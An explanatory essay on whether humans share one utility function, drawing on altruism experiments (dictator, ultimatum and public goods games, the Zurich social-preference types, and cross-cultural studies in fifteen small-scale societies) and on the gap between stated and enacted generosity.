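# Do humans share a common utility function? Evidence from altruism and from the gap between intention and action

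## What it would mean for humans to share a utility function

In economics and decision theory, a utility function represents a person's preferences by giving a higher number to whichever of any two options the person prefers. Some economists, evolutionary psychologists and writers on ethics have held that all human beings share one such function, or something close to it. Yet people behave differently. One woman gives a tenth of her salary to strangers abroad, while her neighbour on the same salary gives nothing. The two may want different things, or they may want the same things but have different bills to pay, different beliefs about what a donation achieves and different amounts of self-control.

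Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes do not "differ importantly between people" and that economists should trace differences in behaviour to prices and incomes, though they granted that the thesis cannot be directly proved. Others base the case for shared values on a common evolutionary origin, or on the expectation that people would come to agree if they had all the facts and enough time to argue. Altruism, in the broad sense of concern for other people, is a demanding test of these views because helping usually requires giving something up, and people differ visibly in what they will give up. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because many people say they would help and then do not, and an observer has to decide whether what they say or what they do shows what they value.

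### Preferences as numbers

A utility function represents a preference ordering, which ranks options from least to most preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) requires this ordering to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If the set of options is finite, a person whose preferences meet both conditions has a utility function u, where u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the person finds B at least as preferable as A.

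Completeness is a demanding requirement when other people's lives are at stake. The encyclopedia's example is whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty. Strictly speaking, someone with no view on how these compare has no utility function over those options, and so cannot share one with anyone else.

So far the numbers show only the order of a person's preferences, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 900. To measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two cities, then adjust the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If she stops minding when the chance of Cardiff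 is three-quarters, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Bangkok is then 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The second scale is u′ = 4u + 1, and it describes the same preferences as the first, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The same is true of any u′ = au + b with a positive a, so her preferences fix the function only up to its unit and its zero point.

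Two people have the same utility function when they have the same preferences, including preferences among gambles. They need not be equally happy. One traveller may love Cardiff and another may think it only the least bad destination, yet they could rank every destination in the same order. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but in the modern usage utility numbers only record preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces the change to critics such as Vilfredo Pareto, who objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately.

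One view, popular among economists, is that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Most philosophers instead treat it as a judgment that explains choices. On the first view, two people who choose differently from identical options must have different preferences. On the second, they might have exactly the same preferences, and one of them might fail to act on them.

### Three readings of the claim

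On the *same-ranking reading*, humans share a utility function if they all rank states of the world in the same order. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a sick child and there is only one dose of medicine. Each prefers the outcome in which their own child gets it. They rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders, so humans don't share a utility function on this reading.

However, Anna and Ben follow the same rule, since each puts their own child first. On the *same-form reading*, sharing a utility function means that all people give the same weights to self, family and strangers, with family and strangers defined relative to each person. Anna and Ben share a utility function in this sense.

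The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains how moral philosophers draw this distinction. Derek Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Thomas Nagel's test is to write the reason for an act as a general principle about any person p, then check whether p appears in the condition. "If the act will make someone happy, p has reason to do it" is agent-neutral, because the condition doesn't mention p. "If the act will make p's friend happy, p has reason to do it" does mention p in the condition, so it gives different people different aims. Parfit and Nagel were writing about reasons and moral theories, but the test works equally well for preferences.

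It also shows that the same-form reading does not require kindness. A population of complete egoists would satisfy it, since everyone would follow the rule "me first".

Anna and Ben would share an aim if both wanted parents in general to look after their children, but that is a different preference from Anna's. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* points out, a mother with that aim would have to neglect her own children whenever this increased the total amount of parental care in the world.

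Suppose also that Anna would give up a week's wages to get medicine to a stranger's child, while Ben, who earns the same, would give up only an hour's. Both still put their own child first, but they no longer give strangers the same weight, so the same-form reading is false of them too. Only the *same-ingredients reading* is true of them, on which all people have the same kinds of concern but in different amounts. This much weaker claim allows people to want very different things in practice.

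### When a person helps

A simple model makes the differences in amount measurable. Horner, Quillien and Moore (2025), in *Exploring the Intuitive Theory of Empathy*, write the value of a helpful act to the person considering it as

U = λB − C

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper, and λ (lambda) is the weight the helper puts on the recipient's welfare. The person helps when λB exceeds C, or in other words when λ is greater than C/B. A λ of 1 means that a unit of benefit to the other person counts as much as a unit of cost to oneself. A λ of 0 means that it counts for nothing, and a negative λ means that the person would pay to do harm.

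If helping gives the recipient a benefit of 50 and the helper loses 2, anyone with a λ above 0.04 helps. If the helper loses 25, only people with a λ above 0.5 help.

| Weight on the other person (λ) | Value of the benefit to the helper (λ × 50) | Helps at a cost of 2? | Helps at a cost of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.5 | No | No |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
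| 1 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

At the low cost, four of these five people behave identically, although the most generous of the four cares twenty times as much as the least generous. Seeing nearly everyone hold a door or give directions therefore shows that nearly everyone's λ is above some low threshold, but it cannot show that people's weights are equal.

A refusal to help likewise doesn't show how much a person values someone else's welfare. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, give the example of someone who will not hand over a coat on a cold night. That person might value their own warmth slightly more than the other's, or might want the other to freeze. Each yes-or-no choice tests only one threshold, so a researcher would need 49 such choices to measure a λ between −2 and 3 to within 0.1.

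Their alternative is a slider. At position x the chooser receives −ax² + b and the other person receives 2ax + c, where a, b and c are constants that set the size of the payments. Each further step to the right gives the other person the same extra amount but costs the chooser more than the step before. The chooser's total utility is −a(x − λ)² plus a constant, which peaks at x = λ, so the position a person chooses is their λ. In a first experiment with hypothetical payments, 30 Americans used the slider for ten people they knew, including adversaries. The average λ was 0.86 toward the closest person and −0.86 toward the most distant. λ therefore depends on the relationship as well as the person, so any test of the same-form reading has to compare friends with friends and strangers with strangers.

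Units are a further problem, because utility functions alone can't be used to compare one person's gains with another's. Researchers usually measure B and C in money and assume, as Qi and his co-authors do, that a dollar adds the same welfare to both parties. If that assumption is false, inferring λ from people's choices is unreliable. Suppose two people with a λ of 0.6 could each pay $25 to give a stranger a benefit of 50, which each would value at 30. Losing $25 weighs 25 for the first person but 40 for the second, who is behind on the rent. The first helps and the second refuses, although they care about the stranger equally. Stigler and Becker recommend this kind of explanation, and the two choices alone are not enough to rule it out.

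Two groups can differ in measured altruism without differing in how much they care about others. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) asked 300 participants to choose repeatedly between taking a sum for themselves and giving a sum to someone else. Participants who had to add two numbers to find each amount chose the other person significantly more often than those who saw plain amounts, although harder arithmetic is no reason to care more about strangers. When participants later had to say which of two numbers was larger, with nobody's welfare involved, the group that had to add showed a similar shift away from the number that had earlier been their own payment. Witzig concludes that the perception of numbers probably drove much of the effect.

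### Feelings, motives, acts and words

The word "altruism" can refer to a motive, a feeling or an act, and these do not always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines an altruistic motive as an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, meaning a desire held for its own sake and not as a means to praise, pleasure or relief. Empathic concern is the sympathy and tenderness that someone in need can evoke. The psychologist Daniel Batson, who calls it simply empathy, separates it from personal distress, the alarm and upset that a witness feels on their own account. A helpful act is any behaviour that benefits someone. A person can feel empathic concern and still not help, because another desire is stronger, or can help without feeling any, for instance to avoid blame.

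Batson and his colleagues tried to separate these motives in a 1986 experiment. Students read notes from "Janet", a lonely first-year student, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. The researchers told some readers to imagine how she felt and others to study her writing objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody would know if they declined. Readers who had imagined her feelings offered more time than the others, whether or not anyone would find out. This counts against fear of disapproval as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out other self-interested motives, such as a wish to avoid feeling guilty.

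The λ in the model doesn't reflect why people give, so someone who gives from tenderness and someone who gives to protect a reputation have the same λ if they make the same choices. Ordinary people do seem to connect empathy with the weight a person places on someone else's benefit. When Horner and her co-authors gave participants short stories about a man who could help a friend in need, participants thought he was more likely to help if he felt empathy, and they gave the friend's benefit slightly more weight in those predictions. The study measured people's expectations about helpers and did not observe anyone helping.

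*Stated altruism* is what people say they would do for others, and *enacted altruism* is what they do when helping requires a real sacrifice. The *intention-action gap* is the difference between what people intend or say they will do and what they then do. In the model, a woman who says she would pay 25 to bring a stranger 50 is claiming a λ above 0.5. If she refuses when asked to pay, her conduct implies a λ below 0.5. She may have overstated her concern, the cost may have seemed larger when she had to pay it, or she may have meant what she said and failed to carry it out. In the last case, her refusal is poor evidence of what she values.

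### The dictator game

Much of the evidence on altruistic behavior comes from the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say in the split. *Willingness to be the recipient during the dictator game* notes that entirely self-interested players would give nothing, yet most give something even when they play once and anonymously. *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites Engel's meta-analysis of 131 studies, which found that players gave an average of 28.35% of the money, with gifts clustering at 0% and 50%.

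The simple model cannot produce the peak at 50%. Each dollar given costs the player a dollar and gives the recipient a dollar, so a player with a λ below 1 should keep everything and one with a λ above 1 should give everything away. Qi and his co-authors add a penalty for inequality, equal to the gap between the two payoffs multiplied by κ (kappa), the strength of the player's dislike of inequality. Each dollar given narrows the gap by two dollars until the shares are equal, so a player with a λ below 1 will give half if λ + 2κ is greater than 1 and will otherwise keep everything. With λ at 0.3, a player whose κ is 0.4 gives half and a player whose κ is 0.3 gives nothing, so people at the two peaks may be far more alike than their giving suggests.

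Players' choices in the game also reflect motives that have little to do with the recipient, such as caring about their reputation, wanting to do what the experimenter seems to expect, or wanting to think well of themselves.

### What would count as evidence

Conflicts of interest test the same-ranking reading. The reading would gain support if people on opposite sides of a conflict wanted the same outcome, for example if Ben, like Anna, hoped that her child would get the medicine. One pair of well-informed parents who want opposite outcomes is enough to refute it, unless its defender can show that they would give up their partiality on reflection.

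Testing the same-form reading requires comparing people who have the same relationship to the person in need, would make the same real sacrifice by helping, and understand the choice equally well. If their weights become more similar as these conditions do, the reading gains support. Large differences that persist, and that the same people show again on another day, are evidence against it. Widespread help that requires almost no sacrifice is not evidence either way.

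Evidence for the same-ingredients reading would be a pattern that people share, with a parameter that varies from person to person. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, a study of extraordinary altruists, describes one candidate. Across settings and cultures, the amount v that people will forgo for someone else falls with social distance N along a curve of the form v = V₀/(1 + kN), where V₀ is the starting value and k sets how steeply generosity drops. If V₀ is 100, a person with a k of 0.01 and a person with a k of 0.09 give up similar amounts for a spouse at distance 1 (99 and about 92) but very different amounts for a stranger at distance 100 (50 and 10).

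A person who lacked one of the ingredients would be evidence against this reading. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from the overall evidence that a large majority of people have some sort of social preference, such as concern for others' welfare or for fairness, and that purely self-interested people are a minority. That minority is still an exception to a claim about everyone. A defender could reply that these people have the concern in an amount of zero, but then no observation could count against the reading. To have any content, the reading must predict that everyone will give up at least something for another person when the sacrifice is small enough and the need is plain.

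## Utility functions estimated one person at a time

The most direct way to find out whether people share a utility function is to estimate one for each person and compare the results. Economists ask each participant to make a series of choices in which the cost of helping varies, then look for the function that best fits all of them. A single dictator game is not enough, because many different preferences could lead someone to give $3 out of $10.

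### Changing the price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow participant. Each student made eight or eleven decisions. In one, the student had 75 tokens, each worth one point to the student if kept and two points to the other person if passed on. In another, each token was worth two points if kept and one if passed on. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

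GARP is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A person who chooses A when she could have had B reveals that she finds A at least as good as B. GARP requires that if her choices rank A at least as high as B, directly or through a chain of other options, she never picks B when she could have had A with tokens left over. With budgets of this kind, some well-behaved utility function fits a person's choices if and only if they satisfy GARP.

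Suppose a student has 75 tokens, each worth 2 points to her if she keeps it or 1 point to another person if she passes it on. She passes on 65, which leaves her with 20 points and the other person with 65. When the values are reversed, she passes on only 10, which leaves her with 65 points and the other person with 20. Both times she could have had the result she chose the other time, with more than 20 tokens left over to make both people richer. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce this pair of choices.

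Only 18 of the 176 students in the experiment broke the axiom or one of two related ones, and in all but four cases a tiny change to their choices would have removed the problem. Only three students had serious violations. The test was demanding. When Andreoni and Miller simulated students who chose at random, 78% of them failed over eight decisions and 95% over eleven.

Nearly every student therefore had a utility function for these choices, but these functions differed. Forty students kept everything at every price. Twenty-five always equalised the two payoffs, and eleven maximised the total by giving the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the remaining students to the closest of these three patterns.

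| Type | Points for self and other when giving is cheap | Points for self and other when giving is expensive | Students who fit exactly | Share of students, including near fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 75 and 0 | 150 and 0 | 40 | 47% |
| Equalising | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 25 | 30% |
| Total-maximising | 0 and 150 | 150 and 0 | 11 | 22% |

When giving is expensive, the selfish student (λ = 0) and the total-maximiser (λ = 1) make the same choice, so researchers can tell them apart only by varying the price of giving.

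All of these students fit a single family of functions,

U = [aπₛ^ρ + (1 − a)πₒ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where πₛ is the chooser's own payoff, πₒ is the other person's, a is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, and ρ (rho) sets how willing the chooser is to trade one payoff for the other. At a ρ of 1 only the weighted sum matters, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity only the smaller payoff matters. Among the students who did not fit a pattern exactly, the estimated a was 0.76 for the nearly selfish, 0.65 for the near-equalisers and 0.58 for those close to maximising the total.

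The last 34 students also faced decisions that this family of utility functions cannot describe. The experimenters fixed the division of the tokens, and the student chose how much every token would be worth, up to ten cents. If a student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, choosing ten cents would give her $1 and the other person $13. Choosing six cents would give them $0.60 and $7.80. Eight of the 34 chose less than ten cents at least once, giving up some of their own money to reduce a stranger's earnings. They did this mostly when the other person stood to get more than they did.

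### Disliking inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a function that allows the same person to be generous in one situation and destructive in another. For two people, as Fehr and Charness present it in their review, it is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − α·max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β·max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

Here πᵢ is the person's own payoff and πⱼ is the other person's. The parameter α (alpha) is how much it bothers her to have a dollar less than the other person, and β (beta) is how much it bothers her to have a dollar more. Only one of these penalties applies at a time. Qi and his co-authors instead used a single penalty, κ, for a gap in either direction.

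Suppose a woman has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6. If she has $8 and a stranger has $2, her utility is 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4. An equal split would give her 5, so she shares. If she has $2 and the stranger has $8, her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and she would rather both had nothing. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can accept or refuse it, she can bring that about by refusing, which leaves both players with nothing.

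Her λ therefore depends on who is richer. It is β/(1 − β), or 1.5, when she is ahead, and −α/(1 + α), or about −0.33, when she is behind. A fair comparison between two people has to hold constant whether each is ahead or behind, and their relationship to the person whose payoff they are weighing.

### Three types in Zurich

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) estimated these weights twice for the same people. They recruited 200 students at two Zurich universities in February 2010, and 174 came back in May to make the same 117 choices again. Each choice was between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous stranger, who had first acted kindly or unkindly in 78 of the choices and had done nothing beforehand in the other 39. The researchers dropped 14 students who switched back and forth so often that no stable weights fitted their choices, which left 160.

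Bruhin and colleagues sorted the students with a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a set number of types, each with its own weights and its own degree of randomness in choosing. A computer searches for the weights and the share of people in each type that make the observed choices most probable, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type. The researchers choose only the number of types. With three types, the estimates imply the following values of λ, listed for February and then May.

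| Type | Share of students | λ when ahead | λ when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5%, 35.6% | 0.86, 0.98 | 0.19, 0.24 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4%, 54.4% | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Behindness-averse | 12.1%, 10.0% | −0.13, −0.05 | −0.30, −0.25 |

When ahead, a typical strong altruist in February would pay up to 86 cents to give a stranger a dollar, while a moderate altruist would pay up to 15 cents. The behindness-averse students showed no statistically detectable concern either way for a poorer stranger's payoff, but they would pay to reduce a richer stranger's. Bruhin and colleagues put that payment at 78 cents per dollar destroyed, although the formula they use for the other types gives about 30 cents.

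Three months later, 76% of the students fell into the same type as before. Given the sizes of the groups, chance alone would have produced a match about 41% of the time. The altruistic types were more stable, with 84% of the moderate altruists and 74% of the strong altruists keeping their type, compared with only 9 of the 19 behindness-averse students. Responses to kindness were less stable than the basic weights. Across the whole sample, the extra weight that students gave to a stranger who had been kind to them fell by more than half between February and May.

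The types also helped to predict what the same students did in other games. In ten trust games, a student who had benefited from a stranger's trust could pay to reward it. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic facts explained 6% of the variation in who did so, and adding the predictions from the three types raised this to 35%. Replacing the type predictions with ones based on each student's own weights gave 34%, and using both gave 37%. Much, but not all, of the apparent variety within a type was therefore noise. These were all laboratory games, so the results don't show how the same people behave elsewhere.

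### What the method contributes

Nearly half of Andreoni and Miller's students were selfish or close to it, yet Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type. The price of giving can explain much of this difference. Andreoni and Miller's students had to give up at least a quarter of a point for each point the other person received, and most were never offered a price below a third. At those prices, a moderate altruist from Zurich, with a λ of 0.15, would have kept every token and counted as selfish.

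The number of types is also partly a matter of judgement, because no standard statistical test settles it. Bruhin and colleagues chose three because that number assigned students to types most clearly. With two types, the behindness-averse group merged into the others, and with four, the moderate altruists split in two. In both cases the estimated weights changed significantly between February and May. This is a good reason to prefer three types, but it doesn't show that people in general fall into three types.

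Results also depend on who takes part. Fehr and Charness compare studies that used the same test to classify people as altruistic, inequality-averse, spiteful or selfish. Among students in Austria, Germany and Poland, 29% to 58% were selfish and at most 12% were inequality-averse. In broad samples of adults in Denmark, Germany and the United States, 5% to 20% were selfish and 23% to 68% were inequality-averse. The share of each type found in Zurich is therefore a poor guide to its share in the general population.

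The estimates also depend on the kind of game. Fehr and Charness cite a meta-analysis of 297 estimates from 41 articles, in which α averaged 0.27 and β averaged 0.39 in dictator games. In games where players respond to each other's moves, and may come to see each other as opponents, α averaged 0.73 and β averaged 0.21. Fixed features of a person should not vary this much with the rules, so the estimates must partly reflect the situation.

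Estimates also depend on which formula is fitted. Giving in an ordinary dictator game narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs, so a formula without a separate term for altruism will count generosity as dislike of inequality. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tried to avoid this confusion by drawing the payoffs at random and comparing 526 candidate utility functions. The best had seven parameters. Most people put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times more heavily. Leaving aside any concern about inequality, that ratio corresponds to a λ of about 0.11, close to the figures for Zurich's moderate altruists. Participants also minded being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what economists have usually assumed.

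### Spite

Estimates of how many people are spiteful vary because researchers define spite in two ways. On the stricter definition, spiteful people dislike a stranger's gain whether the stranger is richer or poorer than they are. In the studies that Fehr and Charness compare, roughly 2% to 10% of students and 8% to 14% of other adults met this definition. On the looser definition, anyone who would pay to make a richer stranger poorer is spiteful. That includes inequality-averse people, who made up 65% of one German sample in which only 14% were strictly spiteful.

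Some people won't benefit someone else even when doing so costs them nothing. In an experiment that Fehr and Charness describe, participants could choose either 400 for each person or 400 for themselves and 750 for the other, and 31% chose the equal split. They may have disliked the other person's gain or only the inequality, and we can't tell which from this choice alone. Stanley and colleagues separated these motives and found that antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates had suggested.

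### Acting as if everyone did the same

People may also care about what kind of act they are performing, apart from who ends up with what. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, added such a motive to the usual concerns about being ahead or behind. They call it Kantian after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. In its simplest form, leaving out inequality, a person's utility is

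U = (1 − κ)·(own payoff, given what the other person does) + κ·(own payoff if the other person did the same)

where κ now stands for the strength of the moral concern, from 0 to 1, and not for Qi's inequality penalty.

Suppose two people can each cooperate or cheat. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 8 and the other person gets nothing. Someone who expects to be cheated gets a utility of 6κ from cooperating and 2 from cheating, so she cooperates if κ is above one third. If she expects cooperation, she gets 6 from cooperating and 8 − 6κ from cheating, which gives the same threshold. If κ is above one third, she therefore cooperates whatever she expects, even if she gives the other person's welfare no weight.

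Van Leeuwen and Alger found that people differed considerably, and described their participants as two or three types. Every type showed some Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being ahead, being behind, or both. An earlier version of the study under the same title, by van Leeuwen, Alger and Weibull (2019), found two types, so the number of types is again less certain than the finding that people differ.

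Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, used the same data to predict who would refuse low offers in an ultimatum game. In their three-type version, two of the types would refuse. These two have similar levels of moral concern but different attitudes to inequality, and as dictators one would give nothing while the other would give a substantial share. If we saw only their refusals, the two types could appear to share a sense of fairness.

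### One formula, different weights

A single formula can describe all these people even if their utility functions differ, because a formula with free parameters is a family of functions. In Fehr and Schmidt's version, a person with α and β at 0 is a complete egoist, and a person with a β of 0.6 gives away half of what she has. The same-form reading requires people to give others the same weights, and these weights differ. The Zurich students faced the same choices about the same kind of anonymous stranger, yet when they were ahead, some would pay nearly six times as much as others to give that stranger a dollar.

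There is little evidence that the differences come from noise, unequal need for money or unequal skill with numbers, as a defender of the same-form reading could argue. Pure noise would not put three-quarters of the students back in the same type after three months. Fehr and Charness find little sign that income affects the estimates. Witzig's experiment showed that harder arithmetic can make people look more generous, but Bruhin and colleagues found no correlation between a student's type and cognitive ability, or any of the personality and demographic measures they collected. Students may still have differed in some lasting belief, for instance about what the experimenters wanted to see. That explanation would have to account for a wide range of choices at many different prices, and none of these studies offers evidence for it.

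Asking people about society gives better evidence of agreement than asking about their own money. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and party support. Participants chose between imaginary societies with different averages and spreads of life satisfaction, without knowing what position they would occupy. Most were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, and their aversion to inequality was unrelated to their politics.

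Cooper and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared view of fairness. However, two groups can have the same average while the people within each differ widely. Some parties also had only 10 or 22 supporters in this sample. The choices were hypothetical, and hiding each person's position removes the conflict between self and others, which is where the Zurich students differed most. The result makes it less likely that left and right want fundamentally different things for society, but we can learn little from it about how much any one person would give up for someone else.

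The same-ingredients reading fits these experiments much better, and one failed prediction counts in its favour. The estimated weights for Zurich's behindness-averse students implied that they would never reward a stranger who trusted them. They often did when the cost was low or moderate, about as often as the moderate altruists. So they had some concern for others, or at least a readiness to return a kindness, that had not shown up in their choices about strangers who had done nothing for them. Still, this is the average behaviour of a small group, and a group with that average can include someone who never gives anything. University students are also a poor sample for finding people who may lack the concern altogether, as some people with psychopathy may.

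## Sharing money in fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all experiments on sharing used university students, who played much the same way in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta. That might mean that people everywhere have the same sense of fairness, or only that students lead similar lives. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, argue that experiments on students alone cannot show which explanation is right. So they and a team of field researchers, mostly anthropologists, took the standard games to people who live by foraging, herding and small-scale farming.

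### The ultimatum and public goods games

In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse the proposer's offer, which leaves both with nothing. Students offer 40% to 45% on average, most often half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any positive amount, and proposers who knew this would offer the smallest amount allowed.

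Fehr and Schmidt's formula can account for such refusals. A responder who is offered a share s below one half would get 1 − 2s less than the proposer, so she refuses if s is less than α/(1 + 2α). With an α of 0.5, she refuses anything below a quarter. Offers are harder to interpret, because a proposer may offer half out of fairness or only to avoid a refusal. Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, helps separate the two motives.

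In the public goods game, each member of a group can put money into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund, usually by 50% or 100%, and divides it equally among the members, regardless of how much each contributed. In a group of four whose fund grows by 50%, each dollar contributed returns 37.5 cents to every member, so the giver loses 62.5 cents and the other three gain $1.125 in total. Someone who cares only about these gains and losses contributes if her λ is above 0.56, or above 0.33 if the fund doubles. Students contribute 40% to 60% of their money on average, though most give either everything or nothing.

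People played each game once and anonymously, so a generous player could not expect a better reputation or a favour in return. They also played for real stakes. *Experimenting with Social Norms*, the project's later book, notes that this makes people less likely to claim things they would not act on, as they often do when questions are hypothetical.

### The Machiguenga

The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon were the first people to break the pattern. Their families hunt, fish and grow most of what they need, and seldom cooperate with other families. For *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (2000), Henrich paired 42 people from one community to play the ultimatum game for a stake worth 2.3 days' pay from the companies that sometimes hired local workers. For comparison, he ran nearly the same game with 30 anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles for $160, also about 2.3 days'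 pay.

The students in Los Angeles offered 48% on average, while the Machiguenga offered 26%. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15%, yet Machiguenga responders refused only one of the 21 offers. Several told Henrich that they would accept any money regardless of what the proposer kept, and they seemed to regard being the responder as bad luck rather than unfair treatment. The students usually said they would refuse less than a quarter. Some of those who had offered half wanted to be fair, while others had considered offering less but were afraid of a refusal.

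### Fifteen societies

To find out whether this was peculiar to one village, twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. The stakes were worth at least a day's wages, and ten days' wages in the Indonesian whaling community of Lamalera.

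| Group | Livelihood | Mean offer | Most common offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | Slash-and-burn farming | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Slash-and-burn farming | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and farming | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and farming | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
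| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling and trade | 58% | 50% | Not comparable |

In Lamalera, the researcher used cigarettes instead of money and showed responders low offers that he had made up, so their refusals don't show how people there treated real offers.

Henrich and colleagues drew five conclusions:

1. In no society did people behave as if they cared only about their own earnings.
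2. Behaviour varied much more between these societies than between groups of students.
3. Offers were higher where people relied more on markets and on cooperation beyond the family.
4. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict what an individual would do.
5. People often played in ways that resembled their everyday dealings.

The ultimatum game alone gives only moderate support to the first conclusion. In about half the societies, responders accepted nearly everything, as selfish people would. Proposers in most societies offered more than would have maximised their earnings, but they couldn't know how often people would refuse. Henrich and colleagues calculate that in several groups a proposer who was very pessimistic about refusals would have offered almost as much as people did.

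The dictator game removes this doubt. Researchers ran it in three of the societies, and the average gift was 20% among the Hadza, 31% among the Orma, who are Kenyan herders, and 32% among the Tsimane. No Tsimane player kept everything, although that is the most common choice among students. This supports the same-ingredients reading, because even people with little experience of sharing outside the family gave something to an anonymous partner.

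Differences in circumstances do not easily explain the second conclusion. In one Ecuadorian community, Achuar and Quichua people live side by side and often intermarry. Both groups played for the same stakes in the same local economy, and the researcher paired them at random, so proposers from each faced the same chance of a refusal. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%, though the two groups may have held different beliefs about what a partner would accept.

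### Gifts, whales and village funds

The refusals among the Au and the Gnau are particularly hard to reconcile with the formulas that economists fitted to students. Responders in these groups turned down offers above half about as readily as offers below it. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder offered 60% would come out ahead of the proposer by 20% of the stake, so she would refuse only if her β were above 3, meaning that she minded each dollar of advantage more than losing three dollars.

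*In Search of Homo Economicus*, the first report on the project, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), suggests an explanation based on local customs. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt, and the giver can later demand repayment at an awkward time. People therefore often refuse such gifts. The partners were anonymous, so nobody could have collected a debt, but an unexpected offer may have caused the same anxiety as an unexpected gift.

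Lamalera's high offers also have a parallel in daily life. After a successful hunt, someone carefully divides the whale among the crew, the sailmaker and other members of the community, and players may have divided ten days' wages in the same way. Such parallels are easy to find once the results are known. The Hadza and the Aché both share meat widely, yet the Hadza made low offers and often refused them, while the Aché made high offers and refused none. Henrich and colleagues explain that the Hadza share reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism. That may be right, but if the Hadza had made high offers, their meat-sharing could have explained those too.

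The Orma provide a better test. They recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road, to which richer households should give more. Richer players did contribute more in this game, but they did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which no one associated with a harambee. If richer people generally cared more about others, they should have given more in both games. The Orma seem instead to have followed a rule specific to village collections.

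### Markets and cooperation

Henrich and colleagues propose that people who produce things together need rules for dividing the proceeds, and that people who trade regularly get used to dealing fairly with strangers. To test this, the field researchers ranked their societies by reliance on markets, standing in a line and changing places until they agreed on the order. They used the same method to rank the societies by payoffs to cooperation, meaning how much people's livelihoods depended on working with others outside the immediate family. They then averaged the market ranking with rankings of settlement size and political complexity, which were closely related to it.

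The line that best fits the results is

mean offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 0.012 × (market integration)

The formula predicts average offers of about 34% for the Machiguenga, who score 1 and 4.5, and about 52% for the people of Lamalera, who score 7 and 9. The actual averages were 26% and 58%, so the formula predicts the direction of the difference but only about half its size. Across all the societies, the two scores accounted for 47% of the variation in mean offers. The 2001 report put this figure at 68%, using a slightly different market ranking.

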